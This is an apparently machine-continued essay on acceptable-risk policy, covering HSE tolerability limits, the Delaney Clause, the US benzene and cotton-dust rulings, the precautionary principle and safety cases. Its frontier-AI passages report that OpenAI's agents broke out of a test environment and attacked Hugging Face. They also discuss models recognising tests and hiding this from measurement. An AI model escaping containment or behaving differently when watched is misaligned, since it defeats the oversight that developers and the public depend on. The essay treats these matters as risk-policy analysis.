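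At the launch, Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", as EHS Today reported in *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*. The scheme allows trade-offs in its middle region, but above the upper limit no ordinary benefit, however large, justifies an activity.

In Britain, an employer must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a fatal collapse in a coal mine, settled what this means. The employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, even if the costs and benefits are about equal.

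Suppose 1,000 people each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. That means an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A device that halves the risk prevents 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.15 deaths if it lasts 30 years. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the device's benefit is £300,000, ignoring the discounting that officials apply to later years. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the employer should buy the device at any price up to £900,000.

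The £2 million figure is a round number. An HSE checklist for these calculations used £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and officials raise the value as incomes grow. British income per head has nearly doubled in cash terms since then, so the equivalent today would be about £2.5 million.

| Value of preventing one death | Benefit of the device | Highest justified price, with a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
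| £1,336,800 (HSE, 2003) | about £200,000 | about £600,000 |
| £2 million | £300,000 | £900,000 |
| £2.5 million (estimate for today) | £375,000 | £1,125,000 |

A device that costs £1 million is therefore optional at the round value and compulsory at the updated one. The choice of factor matters even more. At the Sizewell inquiry, the nuclear inspectors suggested a factor of up to three for workers and, for the public, between two and ten depending on how high the risk was. HSE has no formula for the factor, but setting it above one allows for errors in the estimate, much as Hansson's lifeboats do.

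Most employers never do this calculation. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves detailed demonstrations for unusual activities that have no established good practice yet, and for those that could cause a disaster. In an ordinary workshop, an inspector mostly checks whether the firm follows recognised good practice. So the calculation matters most for new or potentially catastrophic technologies, for which the figures are also least reliable.

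### Where the scheme struggles

Technologies A and B each expose every one of the town's 10,000 residents to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, exactly the upper limit for the public. That limit doesn't distinguish between them, but HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. B's accident has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, so B passes if the criterion is read literally, even though the accident would kill 10,000 people, 200 times the criterion's minimum of 50.

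Analysts often extend the criterion by lowering the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for 10,000 deaths would then be 1 in a million a year, and B would be a hundred times over it. That seems more sensible, but it still treats losing a whole town as a larger version of losing 50 people.

Hansson's problem with the factory's machines also applies here. HSE's limits for individuals apply to a person's total risk from a site, but a firm can easily compare them with the risk from one accident scenario at a time. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises industry's use of such targets.

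HSE expects employers to consider only hazards that are a "reasonably foreseeable cause of harm", because examining every conceivable danger would be a large burden with little benefit. This is reasonable for a warehouse, but for a new technology it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC's "recognized hazards", since both leave out hazards nobody has foreseen.

### A rule without weighing

Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, American law does not count a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Once a suitable test had found cancer, regulators could not consider how small the risk was or how useful the additive might be. The Food Additives Amendment, which contained the clause, also required manufacturers to show that an additive was safe before selling it.

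The rule made sense when scientists knew of no dose of a carcinogen that was certainly harmless and had only crude ways to estimate the effects of small doses. Officials did not have to pretend they knew which doses were safe, and manufacturers could not use optimistic calculations to get around the rule.

But the same rule applied to dangers of very different sizes. In 1987 a federal appeals court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. Chemists also learned to detect ever smaller traces of substances, so a food could come under the ban without becoming any more dangerous. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, although the American market had no other approved artificial sweetener. Congress stopped the ban within months. Later research found that a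 mechanism specific to rats caused the tumours.

The Delaney Clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. In 1987 the US National Research Council pointed out that the clause could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. The new standard was a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which regulators generally take to mean a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in a million.

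The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. This is odd under Lowrance's definition, since hardly anyone had judged the remaining risk unacceptable. A defender would answer that Congress made that judgement in 1958, when it decided to accept no cancer risk from additives, and has not reversed it.

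### When other people bear the risk

Starr's method, surveys and the value of a statistical life are all based on what people prefer. But people's preferences are a good reason for a decision mainly when the same people live with the consequences.

Suppose technology A stands in the town but sends its electricity to a distant city. The city gains £5 million a year, and one town resident dies each year. If a life is valued at £2 million, the net benefit is still £3 million a year. Economists often defend such a result by saying that the city could compensate the town and still be better off. If it never does, the town bears the deaths while the city keeps the whole gain, and the net figure doesn't show this.

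HSE's upper limit rules out the worst versions of this, since no gain to the city would justify exposing the town to a risk above it. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* also recognises that society may want to control risks it considers unfair more strictly than their estimated probability would suggest. But the limit doesn't protect people from smaller risks that bring them no benefit.

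The "broadly acceptable" level is open to the same objection. An annual risk of 1 in a million would mean almost 70 deaths a year if it fell on all of the nearly 70 million people in Britain. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues against ignoring any risk, however small, without considering the benefits of the technology that causes it. If a product is useless, even 70 deaths are too many. He also argues that nobody should decide what is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed.

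Consent to risk is harder to establish than the methods suggest, and people not yet born cannot give it. A worker who takes a dangerous job because no one else will hire her has accepted the risk in a sense, but her wage reflects her lack of options more than her attitude to danger. Poorer people also pay less for safety because they have less money, so a government that took individual preferences literally would put its dangerous plants in poor districts. Most governments avoid this by using one value of safety for everyone, which is fairer but no longer reflects individual preferences.

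If everyone had to consent, one objector could stop a road or a vaccination programme, so an authority has to decide on behalf of people who disagree. The public can have little part in this, however. HSE received over 150 responses to the draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, many of them on behalf of several organisations, and regarded them as generally favourable, but this is a small number for a scheme meant to reflect public opinion.

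### Acceptable risk in frontier AI

AI developers and regulators have not agreed on limits like HSE's for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier AI with aviation, where American guidance says that a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of happening per flight hour.

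Developers instead rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Such a threshold measures a hazard, as the first section defines it. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people want to make such a weapon, whether they could get the materials, and how well the safeguards would stop them.

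Like the Delaney Clause, capability thresholds tie action to a test result, so nobody has to estimate a probability, which helps when nobody can estimate it well. But a positive test under the clause led to a ban, whereas crossing a capability threshold usually leads to more safeguards. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, which brings back the question of how much risk is acceptable.

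Ziosi and colleagues also point out that capability tests miss harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as damage to fundamental rights. Some developers mention benefits alongside risks in their frameworks, but Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and important harms are hard to quantify. Several research groups have proposed modelling particular routes to harm and quantifying them, which would bring AI closer to the practice in aviation.

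Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline without it. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a textbook or a rival's product. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. Suppose every developer releases a model only if it raises the chance of a disaster by no more than 10% over the models already available. Each release passes the test, but if each one adds the full 10%, the chance after 24 releases is about ten times what it was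 at the start. Measuring marginal risk this way repeats Starr's assumption that whatever people live with now must be acceptable.

A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a year before such models existed, would avoid the gradual increase. But it would become harder to estimate every year, and a company that used it would be responsible for risks its competitors had already created. A limit on the total risk from all models would need a regulator, since no single developer controls the total.

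The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the code does not set a level of acceptable risk.

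The last condition covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, but the company writes the criteria. The code also uses a baseline, since companies can skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, if they can show that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has met certain conditions.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and which thresholds they use. The bill that New York's legislature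 passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

These severity cutoffs decide which risks a developer has to report on, and they treat every incident above the cutoff alike, so an accident that killed 51 people and one that killed everyone would both count as catastrophic. They also set no limit on how likely such an incident may be. HSE's criterion for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, so an inspector can tell a company that its estimate is too high. A Californian official can check whether a developer has published its thresholds and kept to them, but the law gives no figure for judging whether the thresholds themselves permit too much risk.

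Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to set criteria for acceptable AI risk with public input, for instance through panels that include people from outside the companies. For now, developers mostly set their own criteria, although they receive much of the benefit and most people exposed to the risk have no say.

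## Must a technology be proved safe, or proved dangerous?

A limit on acceptable risk settles a case only if someone knows whether the technology exceeds it. When nobody knows, a regulator needs a default rule. A permissive default allows people to use a technology until someone shows that it is dangerous, while a precautionary default prohibits its use until someone shows that it is safe.

### One study, two decisions

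Suppose a factory starts using a new solvent, and doctors suspect that it doubles the risk of a rare cancer. Among 1,000 workers who never touch the solvent, about two would develop the cancer over a given period. If the doctors are right, about four in 1,000 exposed workers would develop it. Researchers follow 1,000 exposed workers over that period and find three cases.

A group of this size would have exactly three cancer cases about 18% of the time if the solvent is harmless and about 20% of the time if it doubles the risk, so the study neither confirms the hazard nor excludes it. Under the permissive default, the factory can keep using the solvent because nobody has shown that it causes cancer, whereas under the precautionary default the factory must stop because nobody has shown that it doesn't.

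| | The solvent is harmless | The solvent doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive default | The factory rightly keeps it | Two extra cancers per 1,000 workers |
| Precautionary default | The factory gives up a useful product for nothing | The factory rightly stops |

The default also affects who pays for better evidence. A study of 10,000 workers would find about 20 cases or about 40, a difference researchers could usually detect. The solvent's manufacturer has little reason to pay for such a study under the permissive default, since the results could only reduce its sales, but under the precautionary default it cannot sell the solvent until it has paid for one.

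Someone who takes the trade-off framing might want no default rule. A Bayesian who initially put the chance that the solvent is harmful at 50% would raise it to 52% after the study, multiply that by the extra cancers expected if it is harmful, and compare the result with what the solvent is worth. If she had started at 40%, she would end at 42%. Her answer depends almost entirely on what she believed before the study, and an official with different beliefs would reach a different one. A default rule is cruder, but it treats solvents with the same evidence alike.

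### Benzene and cotton dust

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) faced this problem with benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 it cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It had plenty of evidence of harm well above 10 ppm but very little below. The main exception was a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers, three of whom had died of leukaemia when the expected number was 0.2. None of the three appeared to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm.

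Chance alone would produce three or more leukaemia deaths in only about 1 in 900 such groups. But Dow's researchers did not regard the result as proof, because the three workers had probably handled other carcinogens in their careers and the researchers had found no leukaemia deaths among people with much higher benzene exposure. OSHA answered that it could not rule out benzene as the cause. Under its precautionary policy on carcinogens, it assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as companies could manage without ruining the industry.

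In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. In the main opinion, Stevens (1980) held that OSHA must find a workplace unsafe before it sets a limit, and that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He reasoned that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe, though both carry some risk. A workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk.

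Justice Stevens wrote that if the odds of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water were one in a billion, the risk would clearly not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to choose a point between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million. OSHA had to prove that a significant risk at 10 ppm was more likely than not, but it could use cautious assumptions and did not need scientific certainty. Only three of the nine justices, including Stevens, signed the part of the opinion that contains the odds and the burden of proof, but OSHA has since used about 1 in 1,000 over a working life as its guide.

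An industry witness had estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That comes to 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of one that a reasonable person might call significant. Britain's HSE would tolerate a risk of this size only if it were as low as reasonably practicable. OSHA lost because it had declined to say how large the risk was, although nobody had proved that it was small.

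OSHA then gathered more evidence and set the same 1 ppm limit again in *Benzene* (1987). In *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine calculated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths, and they blamed the courts. The range is very wide, and the method assumes that risk falls in proportion to exposure. The industry witness's rate would give about three deaths for the same years. OSHA was also responsible for part of the delay, since the Court had left it free to try again in 1980. Still, if the low estimate is right, the permissive default caused about ten times as many deaths as the industry witness's rate implies.

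The benzene decision left open whether OSHA, once it had found a significant risk, must also show that a limit was worth its cost. In a case about cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis, or "brown lung", textile companies argued that it must. Brennan (1981), writing for a five-to-three majority in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, rejected the argument. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible", and feasible means capable of being done. Brennan concluded that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits, and had placed workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable.

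OSHA had much better evidence this time, showing that byssinosis became steadily more common as dust increased. At the limit the industry proposed, 25% of yarn workers would have at least the mildest grade of the disease, compared with 13% at the limit OSHA chose. Even a mill that complied with the law was therefore far from absolutely safe. A union wanted a stricter limit, but OSHA judged that mills lacked the technology to meet it.

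According to a later US Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed mills had some biological activity similar to that of dust in textile mills. The Secretary of Labor still found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. The experts unanimously recommended medical checks, both to protect susceptible workers and to gather evidence for an accurate estimate of the risk. Stevens had made a similar suggestion about benzene. Such checks let work continue while evidence accumulates, but they protect workers only if doctors can detect harm before it becomes permanent.

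### Drugs before and after thalidomide

American law requires drug makers to show that their medicines are safe. In 1937 an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so the default was still partly permissive.

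Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. It nearly reached the American market because new drugs were approved automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept it out by repeatedly asking the company for more data. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required makers to prove, with well-controlled studies, that their drugs work.

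The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs even though they damage healthy tissue, because untreated cancer is usually worse. Drug law requires proof before a drug can be sold but weighs its harms against its benefits, whereas the workplace rules allow a substance until it is proved dangerous and give almost no weight to costs. Stevens noted that Congress had also put the burden of proof on pesticide makers, and pesticide law allows some weighing of benefits too.

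| American rule | Who must prove what | Do costs or benefits count after that? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic substances at work | The regulator, that there is a significant risk | Only if protection is not feasible |
| New drugs | The maker, that the drug is safe and effective | Yes, against side effects |
| Pesticides | The maker, that the product is safe | Yes |
| Food additives | The maker, that the additive is safe | Not if the additive causes cancer |

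These laws show that whether to require proof of safety is a separate question from whether to weigh benefits, though people often treat a demand for proof as a refusal to weigh them. Someone who thinks entirely in trade-offs can still want a drug company to produce the evidence.

### Weak and strong precaution

Outside the United States, disputes about defaults have mostly concerned the precautionary principle. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations environment conference in 1992. Under it, lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

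This is a weak version. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not assign the burden of proof or require anyone to act. It covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures, so an economist could accept all of it. Applied by analogy to the solvent, it would stop the factory from defending itself merely by pointing out that the study was inconclusive, but the factory could still argue that stopping would cost too much.

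The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by scientists, lawyers and environmental activists at a conference centre in Wisconsin, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if some of the causal links are not established, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity. The threat does not have to be "serious", so the solvent would easily qualify. The statement also calls for examining the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing, a requirement its critics tend to leave out.

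The European Commission took a middle position in its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. It said precautionary measures should be proportional to the level of protection authorities have chosen, consistent with measures taken in similar cases, and open to revision as evidence comes in. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and they may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission also accepted that measures can rarely reduce risk to zero. Under this approach, a regulator might restrict the solvent for five years and make the manufacturer pay for the study of 10,000 workers.

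### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the demand for prior proof of safety. He argued that people mostly learn what is dangerous through trial and error, so a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error also prevents that learning. Someone who must know beforehand how everything will turn out, he wrote, "cannot do anything at all". Such a rule also prolongs the harm from existing hazards by blocking inventions that might have reduced them.

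That passage appears in the comments on *Draft for comment*, an essay on the philosophy of safety by Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress. The commenter also quotes *Risk and Culture*, in which Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to dealing with it. The factory might replace the suspect solvent with an older one that nobody has studied, much as the Delaney Clause could keep farmers using older pesticides.

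Wildavsky's argument is strong for dangers that show themselves quickly and in small doses. A badly designed ladder soon hurts someone, and the next one is better. The solvent is a harder case for him because people can only learn from errors they notice. The cancers may appear decades later, and two extra cases in 1,000 workers are easy to miss without a deliberate search. Companies used benzene for many years before epidemiologists established that it caused leukaemia. Wildavsky accepted that prevention works better when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. A reply to the comment on Crawford's draft adds that nobody learns from an error that destroys everyone, an exception that the next section examines.

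Crawford himself argues that safety is part of progress. Fire, famine and disease killed people long before industry did, and technology has made people safer from all three. Safety therefore has to be achieved, and doing nothing is not inherently safe.

This is a good objection to treating "stop" as the neutral choice, but it favours the permissive default less than it might seem to. Crawford counts long drug trials as part of pharmaceutical progress, even though they delay new medicines. He also accepts narrow bans, for example on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and temporary bans while scientists work out safety procedures.

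### Forgone technology also kills

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries risks. He had few objections to weaker versions. Selling a new drug may kill people through side effects, and withholding it may kill people it would have cured. If a possible threat to health is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

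In Sunstein's view, the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at one side of the problem. A patient who dies from a drug's side effects can be identified, and the family may sue, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died because a drug arrived a year late.

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is harmless, but has a 1 in 10 chance of a hidden side effect that would make it cause a net 2,000 deaths a year. Either a one-year trial or a year of general use would show whether it has the side effect. Approving the drug now saves an expected 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 700 lives during that year, so approving it is better than waiting for the trial. If the chance of the side effect is 1 in 2, approving now causes an expected 500 net deaths, so waiting is better. Neither requiring proof of safety nor requiring proof of danger is therefore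 the right rule for both drugs.

A supporter of the Wingspread Statement can answer that harming people differs morally from failing to help them, and that a company that profits from a product should carry more of the burden than patients who never agreed to be its test subjects. That answer has some force when a company imposes a risk on strangers, but less when dying patients are asking for the drug. Sunstein's argument also works best when both options put a similar number of lives at risk and doctors can withdraw the drug if it proves harmful.

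### Is the principle incoherent?

Martin Peterson went further than Sunstein. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he offered a formal proof that the principle conflicts with ordinary conditions on rational choice. He took precaution to mean that when two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the act less likely to be fatal.

The contradiction comes mainly from one of his conditions, which is that if the non-fatal prospects of an act get worse, some reduction in the chance of death would exactly make up for the loss. Suppose a town can choose between two power plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, but one gives cheap electricity and the other expensive electricity. The town prefers the cheap plant. Engineers then make the expensive plant gradually safer. The condition implies that at some point, perhaps at 1 in 2,000, the town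 is indifferent between the two. But the expensive plant is now less likely to kill, so the precautionary rule requires the town to prefer it, which contradicts the town's indifference.

The proof assumes that any loss of ordinary benefits is exactly as bad as some risk of death. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem rejected this assumption in 2017, partly because some values may not be measurable on a common scale. But people who reject it for everyday dangers must always prefer the slightest reduction in the chance of death to any amount of comfort, money or pleasure. That would be odd, since people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to a party. Anyone who wants to give safety absolute priority needs to say which dangers are special enough to deserve it.

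### Steel's proportional precaution

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) defends a revised version of the principle. In this version, a precautionary rule has three adjustable parts: how bad the possible harm is, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that the rule justifying a precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly precautions among those that are consistent.

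Steel's consistency test answers Sunstein's objection. Suppose the rule for the drug is "forbid anything that might possibly cause deaths". It forbids both approval and delay, so it fails the test, and the regulator has to require better evidence or a more serious harm before the rule applies. The rule "forbid anything for which there is good evidence of more than 1,000 extra deaths a year" may forbid one option and permit the other. This kind of rule also avoids Peterson's contradiction, since it does not require people always to prefer the act with the lowest chance of death.

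I think Steel's reply answers the charge that precaution is useless or contradictory, but it leaves the hard choice to whoever sets the conditions. A campaigner can require only weak evidence of harm and a regulator strong evidence, and both rules may pass the consistency test while leading to opposite decisions. The efficiency requirement also reintroduces some comparison of costs. For ordinary dangers, proportional precaution may differ from careful cost-benefit analysis mainly in calling for action before reliable probabilities are available.

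### Safety cases

Engineers use safety cases as a more practical compromise between the two defaults. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company makes the argument, as a drug maker does, but has to show only relative safety for a stated use.

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For a valve that could kill a worker cleaning a tank, the claim might be that the valve cannot open while anyone is inside. The company argues that opening the hatch trips a switch that cuts power to the valve, and that the hatch is the only way in. Its evidence is test results for the switch and drawings of the tank. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step, for example by asking what happens if a colleague closes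 the hatch behind the worker. A bare statement that the risk is 1 in a million would give the reviewer much less to examine.

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator must accept an operator's case before the operator can start work.

A serious weakness of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the hazards that caused the fire. A safety case also covers only the dangers its writers have thought of.

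In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for achieving results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

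For these training runs, OpenAI proposed a precautionary default under which training stops unless someone makes the case for continuing. Safety cases usually concern a finished system in its intended setting. OpenAI applied the idea during training because its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so a model could evidently do harm before its release. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the finished model.

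Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would test its own safety cases. Each case must cover the model's training, the barriers that contain the model and the monitoring of its actions. Another team member writes a dissenting report on the case's weaknesses, and the training team must answer it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, staff must begin a plan to pause every affected run. The dissenting report directly addresses the kind of complacency Haddon-Cave found.

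The evidence is also harder to get for AI models. A switch on a hatch works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens, but a model that hid it well would make that measurement unreliable too.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was using safety cases by 18 November, and the new requirements were slowing its releases. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before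 passing each capability threshold.

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist each review the case, and any of them can veto a run. Auditors and the company's safety committee can inspect the case. All three reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, whereas a public regulator makes the equivalent decision for a British oil platform.

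## What changes when a loss cannot be undone?

Trial and error works only when people survive their errors. Doctors can withdraw a harmful drug and engineers can redesign a ladder, but after ruin nobody is left to correct the mistake. The formal case for the survival framing begins with repeated exposure to a small risk of ruin.

Suppose an activity carries a 1% chance of ruin each year. The chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

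Averages can hide the risk of a loss that cannot be undone. Suppose a technology raises a town's income by 5% a year but has a 1% chance each year of destroying the town. Average income across many such towns, counting destroyed towns as zero, grows by almost 4% a year, since 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395, and after a century it is about 48 times its starting level. But no town has that income. Out of 100 towns that adopt the technology, about 37 would be more than 130 times richer and the other 63 would be gone. After 500 years, fewer than one in 100 would be left, though the average would still be rising.

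An investor with a stake in every town might be happy with the average outcome, but the residents of one town have to live through the years in order, and the good years after a disaster are no use to them. Latane (1959) made a similar point about investors, who may be drawn by a small chance of a great gain to a course almost certain to leave them poorer in the long run.

Ruin becomes nearly certain over time only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin stays below 2%. A temporary danger can therefore carry a much lower total risk than one that continues indefinitely, even if both begin with the same yearly risk.

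### Roy's safety-first rule

In 1952 the British economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for investors who mainly want to avoid disaster. The investor picks a disaster level and chooses the portfolio with the lowest chance of ending below it. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, credit Roy with pioneering the management of disastrous risks.

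An investor rarely knows the exact chance of disaster but may have a fair idea of the mean return and the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around the mean. Browne's *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* explains that Roy used Chebyshev's inequality to put an upper limit on that chance. If the mean is above the disaster level d, the chance of falling to d or lower is at most the variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by the square of the gap between the mean and d. To make this limit as low as possible, the investor chooses the option with the highest value of (mean − d) / standard deviation.

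Take two options, X and Y, and let the disaster level be zero.

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 2 |
| Roy's ratio | 1.25 | 3 |
| Highest possible chance of disaster (Chebyshev) | 64% | 11% |
| Chance of disaster if returns follow a bell curve | 11% | 0.13% |
| Mean minus 0.025 × variance | 8.4 | 5.9 |

An investor who follows Roy's rule chooses Y. An investor who ranks the options by mean return minus 0.025 times the variance, a common way to trade return against risk, chooses X. If returns follow a bell curve, an investor who faced the same gamble in ten separate periods would have about a 33% chance of avoiding disaster every time with X, and about a 99% chance with Y.

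The trade-off investor can also be cautious. If she subtracted 0.1 times the variance, she would score X at 3.6 and Y at 5.6 and would also choose Y. But she values a higher return in itself, while Roy's investor values it only because it moves the average further from disaster.

This makes the pure rule too strict for most purposes. Roy's investor would prefer an option with a mean of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.1 to Y because its ratio of 5 is higher, even though Y was already very safe and pays twelve times as much. Paul Samuelson pointed out in *Risk and Uncertainty* that someone who maximises expected utility cannot generally also maximise the probability of some gain. Roy's rule fits expected utility theory only for a person who is indifferent among outcomes above d.

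Later versions of Roy's rule are closer to how most people think about survival. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (2000) describes an investor who first rules out any option whose risk of a large loss exceeds a limit, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected return. She chooses Y if the limit is a 1% chance of disaster and X if it is 20%. The choice also depends on the disaster level, d. When d is above about 4.7, even Roy's original rule favours X.

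Means and standard deviations also provide little information about extreme events. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts the rule to returns that do not follow a bell curve, but such a correction still needs data, and there may be none for a new technology.

### When the harm can spread everywhere

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, applied the idea of ruin to public policy. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would reserve the precautionary principle for actions that risk systemic ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. They argue that nobody should take such an action without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and that whoever proposes it bears the burden of proof. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis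 enough for local harm.

"The Precautionary Principle", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, argues that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. A 1 in 10,000 risk may seem reasonable once, but the same reasoning would justify the next one, and after 10,000 such risks the chance of survival is about 37%. The paper concludes that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

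Another argument, much less convincing, is that total harm depends on how long the destruction lasts. On this view, destruction that lasts forever does infinite harm, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. But humanity will not last forever in any case, so the loss from extinction would be enormous but finite. And if every available option has some chance of ending in ruin, the calculation gives them all infinite expected harm and cannot rank them.

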